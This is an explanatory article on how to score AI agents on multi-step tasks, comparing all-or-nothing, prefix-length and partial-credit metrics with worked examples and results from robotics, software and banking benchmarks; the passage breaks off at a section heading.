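# Prefix, Position-Weighted and Partial-Credit Metrics for Sequential Agent Tasks

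## How a sequence of subtasks is scored

Prefix, position-weighted and partial-credit metrics are ways of scoring an AI agent on work that consists of several subtasks in order. The simplest score for such work is 1 if the agent completed everything and 0 otherwise. Critics usually object that this gives very different runs the same score. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a proposal for measuring reliability on long tasks, contrasts an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks with one that completes a single subtask, and both get zero. Prefix metrics instead count the subtasks passed before the first failure, position-weighted metrics give later subtasks more weight, and partial-credit metrics give credit for each milestone reached. All three start from a list of which subtasks passed or failed. Evaluators make several decisions when drawing up that list, and these can affect the result as much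 as the formula does.

### One run as a list of passes and failures

An agent observes an environment and chooses actions in it to reach a goal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer et al., 2025) describes a run as a trajectory of observations and actions that ends when the agent has fulfilled the instruction or hits a step limit. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard et al., 2026), a test of agents that direct robots, uses "agent" to mean the complete decision-making system, which may combine several models with a planner and a memory, so a score applies to the whole system.

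Suppose a customer writes that she has moved and wants to settle her bill. The agent has to look up her record, update the address, take the payment and notify her. Each step is a subtask if it has its own check: the right record is open, the database holds the new address, the ledger shows the payment, the message has gone out. If only the payment fails, the run is recorded as 1101. *Bank-World* (2026) is a benchmark of this kind built on banking workflows. It runs 25 tasks eight times each in both a single-turn and a multi-turn setting, and reports an average score with partial credit and the share of full passes.

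A list such as 1101 is called an outcome vector. ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee (2025), in *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal*, define it for robot tasks as *y* = [*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ], where *y*ₖ is 1 if subtask *k* succeeded and 0 if it did not. Complete success is the smallest entry in the list, so it is 1 only if every subtask succeeded. They cite a pancake-flipping robot that picked up the spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but had an overall success rate of 17% because it often failed to put the pancake on the plate.

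One proposal is for evaluators to report a success rate for each subtask. Averaging over runs loses the information about which subtasks succeeded in the same run. If 1 marks success and 0 marks failure, two runs of 10 and 01 give a 50% success rate on each subtask, and so do two runs of 11 and 00, but only the second pair includes a complete success.

Four invented agents, each with one run of ten subtasks, make the differences between scores easy to see.

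| Agent | Outcome vector | Subtasks passed | Position of first failure | Complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111110000 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 1101111111 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1011011010 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1111111110 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

This comparison assumes that each agent attempted all ten subtasks and that the evaluator did not mark any subtask down merely because an earlier one had failed. All four agents fail the task as a whole. A plain count of passed subtasks gives A the same score as C, even though A passes nothing after the sixth subtask while C repeatedly fails and then passes again. It also gives B the same score as D, although B's only failure comes early and D's is on the last subtask.

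### Decisions that come before the formula

ElMallah and colleagues leave it to the evaluator to divide the task into subtasks, by hand or with a model's help. They advise a balance, since finer subgoals are more informative but many trivial ones add complexity. The division also affects the score. If an evaluator merged A's first six subtasks into three, A would pass three out of seven, or 43%, compared with 60% for the same behaviour under the original division.

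It is far from obvious how to divide software work into subtasks. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, because single code changes were too small and uneven and whole releases were too coarse. An AI pipeline grouped the changes, and human annotators checked that each resulting task could be solved from its description. For one release of the scikit-learn library, the paper compared the pipeline's milestones with a set drawn up by humans. The humans had grouped changes by what the release was meant to achieve, while the pipeline followed dependencies in the code and tended to split milestones that spanned several modules. Both divisions are defensible, but the same agent would score differently under each.

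When a check needs judgment, the choice of judge also affects the score. On *Bank-World*'s multi-turn tasks, Anthropic's Opus had the highest average score under one grading model and Google's Gemini had the highest under another, though Gemini's lead of 0.571 to 0.566 was well within the uncertainty.

Some subtasks depend on others. Posting a receipt requires a correct postal address, for example, but taking a payment does not. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, records these dependencies as a graph with arrows from each prerequisite to the checks that need it, and counts a check as failed if its prerequisite failed. The partial score is the share of the *n* checks that pass under this rule, *S* = (1/*n*) Σ *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ is 1 if check *i* passes and 0 otherwise.

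Suppose B's failed third subtask was the address update, and subtasks 7 and 9 each send a letter to the address on file. Under this rule B's vector becomes 1101110101, and its passes drop from nine to seven, even if both letters were faultless. The rule makes sense for measuring how the customer fared, since she never got her letters, but as a count of the agent's mistakes it records one error three times.

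Subtasks that come in a fixed order do not necessarily depend on each other. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chains of successive software updates from real projects. Of the 443 updates that came after the first in their chain, 29.8% changed a file that an earlier update had also changed, and 14.2% changed a file that the update just before had changed. This is a crude measure of dependence, since an update can rely on a file without changing it, but it suggests that many neighbouring subtasks were largely unrelated.

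*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, ignores the order of subtasks. It compares the final state of the computer with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, so any valid route can earn credit. Because the checkpoints have no order, the score cannot be based on how many the agent passed before the first failure. Because the check happens at the end of the run, an address that the agent entered correctly but later overwrote fails, even though it would have passed earlier, and a mistake that the agent repaired passes.

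A success rate can change greatly depending on which subtasks the denominator includes. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simulated robot arm at a desk 1,000 chains of five subtasks, each stated as an instruction, and moves to the next only after a success. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a robot policy (the program that controls the arm) on these chains. The policy reached 4,054 of the 5,000 subtasks and completed 3,625. Its success rate was therefore 89.4% of the subtasks it reached, or 72.5% of all subtasks, and it finished 57.1% of the chains.

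Ma and colleagues use the per-attempt rates only for diagnosis, since a failure ends the chain and some kinds of subtask come up far less often than others. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) tests a method that intervenes at a set point in each chain, and it also keeps all 1,000 chains in the denominator, including those that failed before that point. Dropping them would have left only the chains that had succeeded up to then.

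When runs differ in length, the method of averaging affects the score. Bernat and colleagues and *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, compute the fraction passed within each run or task and then average the fractions. An agent that passes both subtasks of a short run and one of ten in a long run scores 55% this way, but 25% if all twelve subtasks are pooled. Bernat and colleagues also fix the list of required subgoals before the run starts, even where the user reveals some of them only midway, so an agent that gives up early is still scored against the full list.

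A zero can mean that the agent failed a subtask or that it never tried. The agent may have run out of steps (*WebArena-Pro* allows 50), or an earlier error may have blocked the check. Deng and colleagues found that faulty code often kept later tests from running. A customer who receives no message is affected the same way in each case, but an engineer needs to know the cause, because four failed attempts and one exhausted step budget call for different repairs. Xu and colleagues treat an update the agent never reached as unsolved when they find where an unbroken run of successes ends. That is reasonable for a headline score, but the raw record should keep a third mark for "not attempted".

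### What the evaluator does after a failure

When a subtask fails, an evaluator can stop the run, let the agent continue from the state it has produced, or restore a correct state and continue from there. *CALVIN* stops the run. In the main setting of *SWE-Milestone*, the agent continues, building each milestone on its own earlier code, including any bugs. In the software part of *EvoArena*, Xu and colleagues restore a correct state after each update by applying the reference solution, regardless of what the agent wrote, so that earlier failures do not compound.

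Suppose an agent always gets the address wrong at subtask 3 but can do everything else, and subtasks 7 and 9 use the address again.

| After-failure rule | Outcome vector | Subtasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1100000000 (last seven not attempted) | 2 |
| Continue from the agent's own state | 1101110101 | 7 |
| Restore a correct state | 1101111111 | 9 |

Every row has the same agent making the same error. If the run stopped at that error, A and D's vectors would not change, but B would drop from nine passes to two and C from six to one. B and D, which now both have nine passes, would then differ by seven.

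Deng and colleagues measured how much the rule matters by giving agents the same milestones under two of these rules. Scores were above 80% when each milestone began from a restored codebase, but the best score was 38.03% when agents continued on their own code. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. These scores combine how many required tests the agent fixed with how much working code it left unbroken, so they are not shares of milestones passed. No agent fully resolved more than 13.37% of milestones when continuing on its own code. Damaged code may not explain the whole gap, because agents in the restored runs also started each milestone without a long history behind them.

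Continuing after a failed subtask gives the agent a chance to recover, which the other two rules largely exclude. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a control system for robots, ran three robot policies on *CALVIN*'s chains, first with one attempt per subtask and then with a verifier. The verifier diagnosed each failure and, where it could, issued a recovery instruction before the robot resumed from where it was. The share of chains completed in full rose from 38.9% to 45.6% for one policy, from 85.3% to 89.4% for another and from 74.3% to 75.7% for the third. If the agent is the complete decision-making system, as Bernat and colleagues say, the higher figures are for a different agent (the policy plus the verifier) as well as a different rule.

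### Step reliability, long-range coherence and consistency

The results an evaluator records depend on two properties of the agent, step reliability and long-range coherence. Let *r*(*h*) be the probability that the agent passes a subtask from a correct state after already working through *h* subtasks itself. Step reliability is the probability of passing a single subtask, most simply *r*(0). Long-range coherence is how little *r*(*h*) falls as *h* grows.

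Agents with quite different weaknesses can earn the same score. One agent might pass each of ten subtasks with probability 0.80, while another starts at 0.98 and drops by 0.04 with each subtask, reaching 0.62 on the tenth. If the subtasks are equally hard and the evaluator restores a correct state after each failure, both agents pass eight of ten on average. Their chances of passing all ten are also close, at about 11% and 10% if the outcomes are independent. But the first agent needs better basic skills, while the second needs shorter jobs or a better way of handling its history.

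In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers. When all past answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, and it fell further as they inserted more errors. Past errors did not lower the accuracy of models that reason in writing before they answer.

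Long-range coherence can thus weaken because the history is long or because it contains mistakes, and restoring the environment does not necessarily remove those mistakes from the history. In *EvoArena* the code returns to a correct state, but an agent with a memory may still draw on its earlier attempts. Long-range coherence can also suffer more than performance on the current step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had a model write down a counter and read it back at every step, and found that inserted blocks of text hurt its tracking of the counter far more than its handling of the current item.

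The state after a successful subtask counts as correct, but it may still be an awkward one for the robot to start the next subtask from. Mees and colleagues tested each *CALVIN* task separately, starting from a recorded state in which the instruction was feasible, which comes close to measuring step reliability directly. Their baseline policy succeeded 53.9% of the time. In chains, it completed the first instruction in 48.9% of cases and the first two in 12.9%, so only about a quarter of the chains that got past the first instruction got past the second. Awkward starting states may explain some of this drop, but the mix of tasks may also differ between positions.

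Consistency is a separate property: whether the agent does the same thing each time it repeats a task. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, measures it with pass^k, the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has about a 10% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The calculation is the same for eight successive subtasks with a constant 75% success rate, so the two are easy to confuse. But each repeat starts afresh, whereas a later subtask is affected by what happened earlier in the run, often including errors.

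An agent can be consistent without ever succeeding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) computes consistency for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeats that succeed, and then averages over tasks. An agent that succeeds on half the repeats of every task scores 0. If agent D failed its last subtask on every repeat, it would get the maximum score of 1, because *p* would be 0.

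## The case for counting only complete success

Agent D passed nine of ten subtasks but scores zero for complete success. Whether that is fair depends on what the user can do with the nine. A clerk can send a missing confirmation of the customer's new address in a minute, but if the missing step is the payment, the customer still owes the money and may not know it. The main argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that many jobs, like the one with the missing payment, have little value until every required step is done, and somebody has to find out which step is missing before they can complete it.

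In one *Bank-World* task, the agent has to divide assets among three business partners, one of whom already holds a claim to an uncollected $275. In 15 of the 32 attempts, the agent paid out exactly the $40,000 available but ignored the $275. The total was correct, but the partner with the claim received $165 too much and the other two received too little. Across the single-turn tasks, the agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of them (30%).

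Checking and finishing an agent's work also takes someone's time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Agents raised coding productivity, but code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the gains did not fully carry over into software output. The study does not show how the work of review and revision varies with the share of the job an agent has finished.

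### When software counts as finished

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the effort needed to finish an agent's work on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

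METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that the project could merge none of them as they stood. Every submission had at least three of five kinds of problem: faulty core functionality, too few tests of its own, poor documentation, formatting errors and other weaknesses in the code. The researchers estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. Critics of all-or-nothing scoring can also cite that figure, since a submission that saves a user about two thirds of the time has some value.

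Four submissions are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones one time in sixteen. METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues on which automated tests decide whether an agent has succeeded. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

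The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes, all of which the projects had previously accepted. METR adjusted for this by dividing acceptance rates by the human changes' 68% acceptance rate. The adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Agents could not respond to feedback, although human contributors normally can, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human solutions also averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with over 500 in the 2025 study, so the move from none to half between the studies is not a measure of progress.

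Both studies compare two definitions of complete success. A change that passed every test had met one of the maintainers' requirements but often missed others, so by their standard the benchmark counted partial work as complete. An evaluator who reports only complete success must still decide what "complete" includes, and reviewers can disagree about work that is nearly complete. The maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, but accepted only 68% of them.

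Problems can also surface after a project accepts the work. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by coding agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects.

### No agreed subtasks, and any valid route

Complete success does not depend on how the evaluator divides the task. Merging some of agent A's subtasks lowered its share of passes, but A fails the whole task under either division. To give partial scores, someone has to choose a division and defend it. For *LongCLI-Bench*, a benchmark of 20 long programming tasks, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) split the requirements by hand wherever a task had no ready-made grading script, then wrote a check for each part. Each task took about 40 hours to build, though most of the other work, such as preparing the environment and a reference solution,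 would also be needed for an all-or-nothing score.

A check on the final result can also accept any valid route, including one that recovers from an invalid action. In one *Bank-World* task, the agent must credit a business for returned goods, minus processing fees. It can credit the net amount, or credit the full amount and charge the fees separately. Both methods raise the balance by $14,942.09 and earn full marks. If the transactions were scored against a list based on one method, the other would be marked wrong.

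This advantage depends on the check accepting every valid result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes that condition in a checklist for benchmark designers. It is easy to violate in software because, as OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise*, developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed code change) to validate that particular change, so other correct solutions may fail them. When METR's maintainers reviewed a sample of changes that had failed the automated tests, they found a valid solution for only one of 27 issues, so the problem seems small on SWE-bench Verified. But where it does occur, one overly strict test takes away all of the agent's credit for the task under all-or-nothing scoring, and only a fraction of it under partial-credit scoring.

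A check on the final result can be too lenient as well. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks involve impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an agent that does nothing leaves the records as they should be.

The final state may also fail to show whether the agent had permission to act. In another *Bank-World* task, a customer wants to keep some money back for payroll but has not yet named the amount. *Bank-World* tested its grading with a run that guessed the correct $6,000 without asking. The run passed every automatic check, and only the AI model that judges the main answer caught the problem.

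### Doing the right things in the wrong order, or not stopping

Partial scores can miss failures that make the result useless. *HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests robot arms on tasks that require memory, such as pressing a button three times. Its main score is the share of required subtasks completed, regardless of their order or whether the robot stops afterwards. A robot told to press red, green and blue scores two thirds if it presses red, red and blue. The paper's strict score requires every subtask in the right order, followed by a proper stop.

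| System | Share of subtasks completed | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| HeLM (keeps written notes of its progress) | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| Keyframe-HLP (keeps images of past events) | 72.9% | 29.3% |
| PCMB-π₀ (keeps a compressed memory) | 39.5% | 0% |
| Naïve-π₀ (no memory) | 16.7% | 0% |

Keyframe-HLP trails HeLM by 13 points on the partial score and by 52 on the strict one, mostly because it often did not stop. In a version of the button task with press counts it had not seen in training, it completed 100% of the required presses but did not stop when the task was finished. The partial score would be badly misleading if the button dispensed medicine.

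However, the failure was missed because the list of subtasks left out stopping, not because the scores were averaged. If Kim and colleagues had listed stopping after three presses as a fourth subtask, the same run would have scored 75%, which would have shown the failure. They also point out that the strict score hides where the weaker systems fail. PCMB-π₀ completed more than twice as many subtasks as Naïve-π₀, yet both have a strict score of zero. Neither system had an explicit way to end a task, so the zeros are weak evidence of how much either one remembered.

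### The arithmetic of long tasks

These zeros are an example of a general problem with all-or-nothing scores. Suppose an agent passes each subtask with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of passing the first two is *p* × *p*, and every further subtask multiplies the result by *p* again. The chance of complete success on *n* subtasks is therefore

*S* = *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of passing each subtask | Complete success on 10 subtasks | Complete success on 50 subtasks |
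|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | about 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

On a task with ten independent subtasks, raising the success rate on each subtask from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the rate of complete success from 0.35 to 0.60. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.70 is an improvement four times as large, but it raises complete success by less than three percentage points. For this reason, some researchers suspect that strict metrics make steady progress look sudden.

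Subtask outcomes are rarely independent, so an evaluator cannot simply calculate *p* from *S*. For example, an agent might understand the task in half of its runs and pass every subtask, but pass each subtask with probability 0.80 in the other half. Its average pass rate per subtask is 0.90. If outcomes were independent, it would complete all ten subtasks in 35% of runs, but it does so in 55% because its failures are concentrated in half of the runs.

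When nearly every run fails, the complete-success score can no longer distinguish better agents from worse ones, a problem called the floor effect. If an agent's true success rate were 3%, 100 independent runs would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Zero successes in 100 runs therefore only suggests that the true rate is below about 3%. With ten independent subtasks, a 3% rate corresponds to a *p* of about 0.70, so an agent that passes 70% of its subtasks and one that passes none could both fail all 100 runs.

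Feng and colleagues report pass rates only a little above the floor. The best was 16.7%, which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both achieved. These models met an average of 47.1% and 50.7% of the new requirements, respectively. Few programs were half finished, even though the averages were near 50%. Opus 4.6 met less than 30% of the requirements in 38.3% of cases and all of them in 20%. Feng and colleagues infer from the many low scores that most runs broke down early. This inference is weak because their score measures how many requirements the agent met, not which one it missed first.

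Their data also support strict scoring. Besides the new requirements, they tested whether each program's existing functions still worked. Every system averaged above 98% on those tests, yet between 12% and 30% of runs broke at least one existing function. Users would notice these failures, but the averages make them look negligible. DeepSeek-V3.1 broke existing functions least often, probably because it accomplished the least and so changed less code. Feng and colleagues avoid rewarding a system for doing little by counting a run as a pass only if it also meets all the new requirements.

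The two scores can also show improvements of very different sizes. When Opus 4.6 received its test results and could try again, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 55.0%, while the share of new requirements it met rose only from 50.7% to 63.6%. The programs that still failed must have met less than 20% of the new requirements on average. Feedback seems to have helped the model finish many half-finished programs but done little for the rest.

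### Mandatory checks with partial credit behind them

An evaluator can insist on the essentials and still give partial credit for the rest. On its single-turn tasks, *Bank-World* calculates the reward as

reward = *G* × (Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ),

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if the agent meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, *w*ᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and *G* is 1 only if the agent meets every mandatory criterion. The main decision and the required actions are always mandatory. In a typical task they carry weights of 0.40 and 0.17, and an accurate status report carries 0.08. An agent that gets only the status report wrong earns 0.92. If it gets only the required actions wrong it earns 0, where an ordinary weighted average would have given it 0.83. Multi-turn tasks have a similar gate, but half of the score behind it comes from automatic checks.

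Partial credit is rare because the gates are so demanding. Of the 1,600 attempts, 812 earned nothing, 658 earned full marks and 130 earned partial credit. Those 130 still changed the rankings. The table compares the average reward under two AI judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with the share of full passes under Sol's grading.

| Setting | Model | Mean reward, Sol as judge | Mean reward, Opus as judge | Full passes |
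|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Sol | 0.638 | 0.645 | 55.0% |
| Single-turn | Gemini | 0.513 | 0.518 | 38.5% |
| Single-turn | Opus | 0.438 | 0.439 | 42.0% |
| Single-turn | Grok | 0.390 | 0.388 | 34.0% |
| Multi-turn | Opus | 0.538 | 0.566 | 44.0% |
| Multi-turn | Gemini | 0.510 | 0.571 | 36.5% |
| Multi-turn | Sol | 0.439 | 0.465 | 42.5% |
| Multi-turn | Grok | 0.426 | 0.422 | 36.5% |

On single-turn tasks, Gemini has a higher mean reward than Opus but fewer full passes. Two of the 25 tasks account for half of the credit Gemini earned from incomplete runs. In seven of eight attempts at one of them, an equipment loan, Gemini's only error was overwriting a review note, which erased the record that supporting documents were already attached. Each of those attempts earned about 0.93. On the same task, Opus overpaid suppliers by $21,320 in five attempts. Few banks would consider the lost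 note as serious as the overpayment, but complete success counts both equally as failures.

On multi-turn tasks, Opus had the most full passes under both judges, whereas the choice of judge determined whether Opus or Gemini led on mean reward. The judges agreed on 98.6% of full-success verdicts and 96.4% of the individual criteria they assessed. Some of that agreement is automatic, because both sets of grades use the same mechanical checks. The differences between models on these tasks were also too small to be conclusive, so this is only modest evidence that complete success is the more stable measure.

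Gates can bring back the floor effect. On one task, releasing payments to suppliers, all 32 attempts earned zero because each failed a mandatory check on available credit. In an attempt that the benchmark's author traced, the agent had read the existing loan balance but left it out of the calculation. An engineer couldn't identify this error from the reward alone and would need the verdicts on the individual criteria. With only eight attempts per model, zero passes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%.

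If the gates are too loose, an agent can earn credit for doing very little. *Bank-World* checks what an agent would earn by doing nothing. The gates guarantee a zero on 45 of the 50 tasks. On the other five, an idle agent could earn between 0.67 and 0.90 if the judge passed every criterion left to its discretion, even though the agent could not achieve complete success on any of them.

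## The case for counting the longest correct prefix

Prefix length is the number of subtasks an agent passes in order before its first failure. Unlike complete success, it distinguishes runs that fail early from runs that fail late. It is still strict in that later successes can't make up for an early failure.

### Prefix length, prefix completion and the survival curve

For an outcome vector *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, the prefix length is

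*L* = Σₖ₌₁ⁿ (*y*₁ × *y*₂ × … × *y*ₖ).

Each product is 1 until the first failure and 0 from that point on. Agent B's vector, 1101111111, gives the products 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, which add up to *L* = 2. Dividing *L* by the number of subtasks gives the prefix completion.

| Agent | Outcome vector | Subtasks passed | Prefix length | Prefix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111110000 | 6 | 6 | 60% |
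| B | 1101111111 | 9 | 2 | 20% |
| C | 1011011010 | 6 | 1 | 10% |
| D | 1111111110 | 9 | 9 | 90% |

B passes three more subtasks than A, but its prefix is only a third as long because it fails the third subtask, and its seven later passes don't count. A's prefix ends at the first of its four final failures, so the other three don't shorten it.

A survival curve shows, for each depth *k*, the share of runs whose first *k* subtasks all passed. If the four agents were four runs of one agent, the curve would start at 100% for the first subtask, then fall to 75% for the second, 50% for the third to sixth, 25% for the seventh to ninth and 0% for the tenth. These shares add up to 4.5, which is the mean of the four prefix lengths (6, 2, 1 and 9). The sum always equals the mean because each run counts towards as many points on the curve as its prefix length. The area under the curve, drawn as bars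 one unit wide, is therefore the mean prefix length, and the height of the last bar is the rate of complete success.

Prefix length also does not depend on what the evaluator does after a failure. The agent that always got the address wrong at subtask 3 has a prefix length of 2 under all three after-failure rules, although its count of passed subtasks varied from two to nine. An evaluator who needs only this score can cut costs by stopping each run at the first failure. Prefix length does depend on whether the agent may retry a subtask before the evaluator records a failure.

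### Expected length at a constant success rate

If an agent passes each subtask with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, it passes the first *k* with probability *p*ᵏ. Adding these probabilities gives the expected prefix length:

E[*L*] = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ = *p*(1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of passing each subtask | Expected length, 10 subtasks | Completion | Expected length, 50 subtasks | Completion |
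|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 2.27 | 23% | 2.33 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 5.86 | 59% | 8.95 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 7.62 | 76% | 17.54 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.47 | 95% | 39.10 | 78% |

Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.70 on ten subtasks barely changes complete success but more than doubles the expected prefix length. Prefix scores can therefore show progress among agents that almost never finish.

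As the series gets longer, the expected length of the correct prefix approaches *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 9 for an agent with *p* = 0.90. Prefix completion keeps falling because those roughly nine subtasks make up a shrinking share of the series. A lower prefix completion on longer tasks therefore doesn't show that the agent has become less reliable.

The formula assumes that every run is equally hard. The earlier agent whose failures were concentrated in half of its runs also averaged a pass rate of 0.90, but its expected prefix length is 6.79 rather than the formula's 5.86.

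Early subtasks also affect the score far more than late ones. If an agent has an independent 0.90 chance of passing each of ten subtasks, lowering that chance to 0.80 on the first subtask reduces the expected prefix length by 0.65. The same change on the tenth subtask reduces it by only 0.04.

### Chained instructions for robots

Robotics researchers have used this score for years. *CALVIN* ends each chain at the first failure, so the number of instructions the robot completes is its prefix length. Mees and colleagues reported the share of chains in which their baseline policy completed at least one, two, three, four and five instructions. These shares form a survival curve. The table shows three versions of the policy that they trained and tested on the same desk. The last column gives the sum of each curve's values.

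| Sensors | Single tasks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean prefix length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 53.9% | 48.9% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.65 |
| Fixed and gripper cameras | 51.8% | 34.4% | 5.8% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.42 |
| Fixed camera and touch sensor | 54.2% | 28.5% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.32 |

The three versions do about equally well on single tasks, and the first two have the same rate of complete success. The first version's mean prefix is twice as long as the third's. Much of this gap appears at the first instruction. Unlike the single-task tests, chains begin with the arm in a neutral position, and Mees and colleagues noticed that performance depended heavily on where the arm started. The shorter prefixes may therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar starting position rather than difficulty with long sequences.

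Later papers usually report the same two results. *NVSPolicy* (2025), a method for controlling robots from instructions, gives the five success rates and the mean number of consecutive successes. *GR-2* (2024), a model trained on large amounts of video, reached a mean of 4.64 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for the best of the other systems tested. *Chain of World* (2026) reached 4.473 after training on all four versions of the desk, and 4.211 when tested on a desk it had not seen in training. The best baselines of Mees and colleagues scored 0.40 and 0.32 in those two settings.

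These scores are close to the maximum. A mean of 4.64 corresponds to a constant success rate of about 97.5% per instruction, so it is hard to tell the best policies apart using chains of five.

### Plans, laboratory procedures and journeys

In *TrustAgent*, Hua, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language-model agents that use simulated tools for jobs in areas such as medicine and chemistry. Each of their 70 tasks had a reference sequence of actions. They counted how many of the agent's actions appeared anywhere in that sequence, and also how many matched it in order from the start. They added the second count because safety checks often have to come before other actions. An agent that prescribes a drug before checking for interactions has done both steps, but the check came too late to protect the patient.

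They then gave the agents relevant safety rules and had another model inspect each proposed action. With GPT-4, the average number of matching actions barely changed, from 2.17 to 2.24, but the matching prefix grew from 1.36 to 1.78. On medical tasks, the number of matching actions fell from 2.90 to 2.65 while the prefix grew from 1.65 to 2.05. A plain count would not have shown the improvement in the order of the actions.

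However, safer plans do not always have longer correct prefixes. On household tasks, GPT-4's prefix shrank from 1.80 to 1.38 while its safety rating rose from 1.80 to 2.57 out of 3. The inspector may have cut some prefixes short by halting runs in which the agent kept repeating an unsafe action. The score also requires the agent to follow the reference sequence, whereas a score based on the executable prefix would only require the actions to work.

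Two 2026 benchmarks use prefix completion because almost no robot finishes their longest tasks. *Zeva* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested robot arms on real laboratory procedures, with 20 runs per task. Its "process score" is the average prefix completion multiplied by 100.

| System | Weighing: complete success | Weighing: process score | Extraction: complete success | Extraction: process score |
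|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeva | 5% | 47.50 | 10% | 67.14 |
| Cosmos3-Edge | 0% | 38.75 | 0% | 50.71 |
| π₀.₅ | 0% | 33.75 | 0% | 31.43 |
| LingBot-VA | 5% | 28.75 | 0% | 40.00 |
| Fast-WAM | 0% | 22.50 | 0% | 58.57 |

On the extraction task, four systems never succeeded, but their process scores range from 31 to 59. On the weighing task, LingBot-VA finished once and Cosmos3-Edge never did, yet Cosmos3-Edge has the higher process score. LingBot-VA's one success scored 100, so its other 19 runs averaged 25. One success in 20 is weak evidence that LingBot-VA is the better system. The process score also uses information from the other runs, though it is still imprecise with so few runs.

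*I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a delivery robot's journey in four stages: leave a building, follow an outdoor route, enter another building and find an object there. Each stage starts wherever the previous one ended. The paper compared a fixed sequence of navigation programs with an agent that runs the same programs but checks whether each stage is complete and replans if it is not. The figures below convert the paper's percentages to numbers of journeys out of 174.

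| System | Left the building | Also finished the outdoor route | Also entered the second building | Also found the object | Prefix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 52 | 35 | 10 | 2 | 14.22% |
| With checks and replanning | 79 | 63 | 33 | 7 | 26.15% |

Complete success rose from two journeys to seven, and the survival counts show that the gain came before the last stage. The agent got 33 robots into the second building instead of 10, but about a fifth of them found the object in either case. The hazard at the last stage, which is the chance of failing there after passing all the earlier stages, was therefore nearly unchanged.

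Prefix completion also depends on which subtask comes first, so a benchmark can produce high prefix scores simply by starting with an easy one. Shu and colleagues tested two-stage journeys in both directions. With the fixed sequence, robots completed 14.0% of the journeys that began indoors and 12.5% of those that began outdoors, but prefix completion was 17.25% and 42.75%, respectively. The outdoor route was much easier. When it came first, 73% of robots completed it, while only 20.5% of the robots that started indoors left the building.

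### Two meanings of chain accuracy in EvoArena

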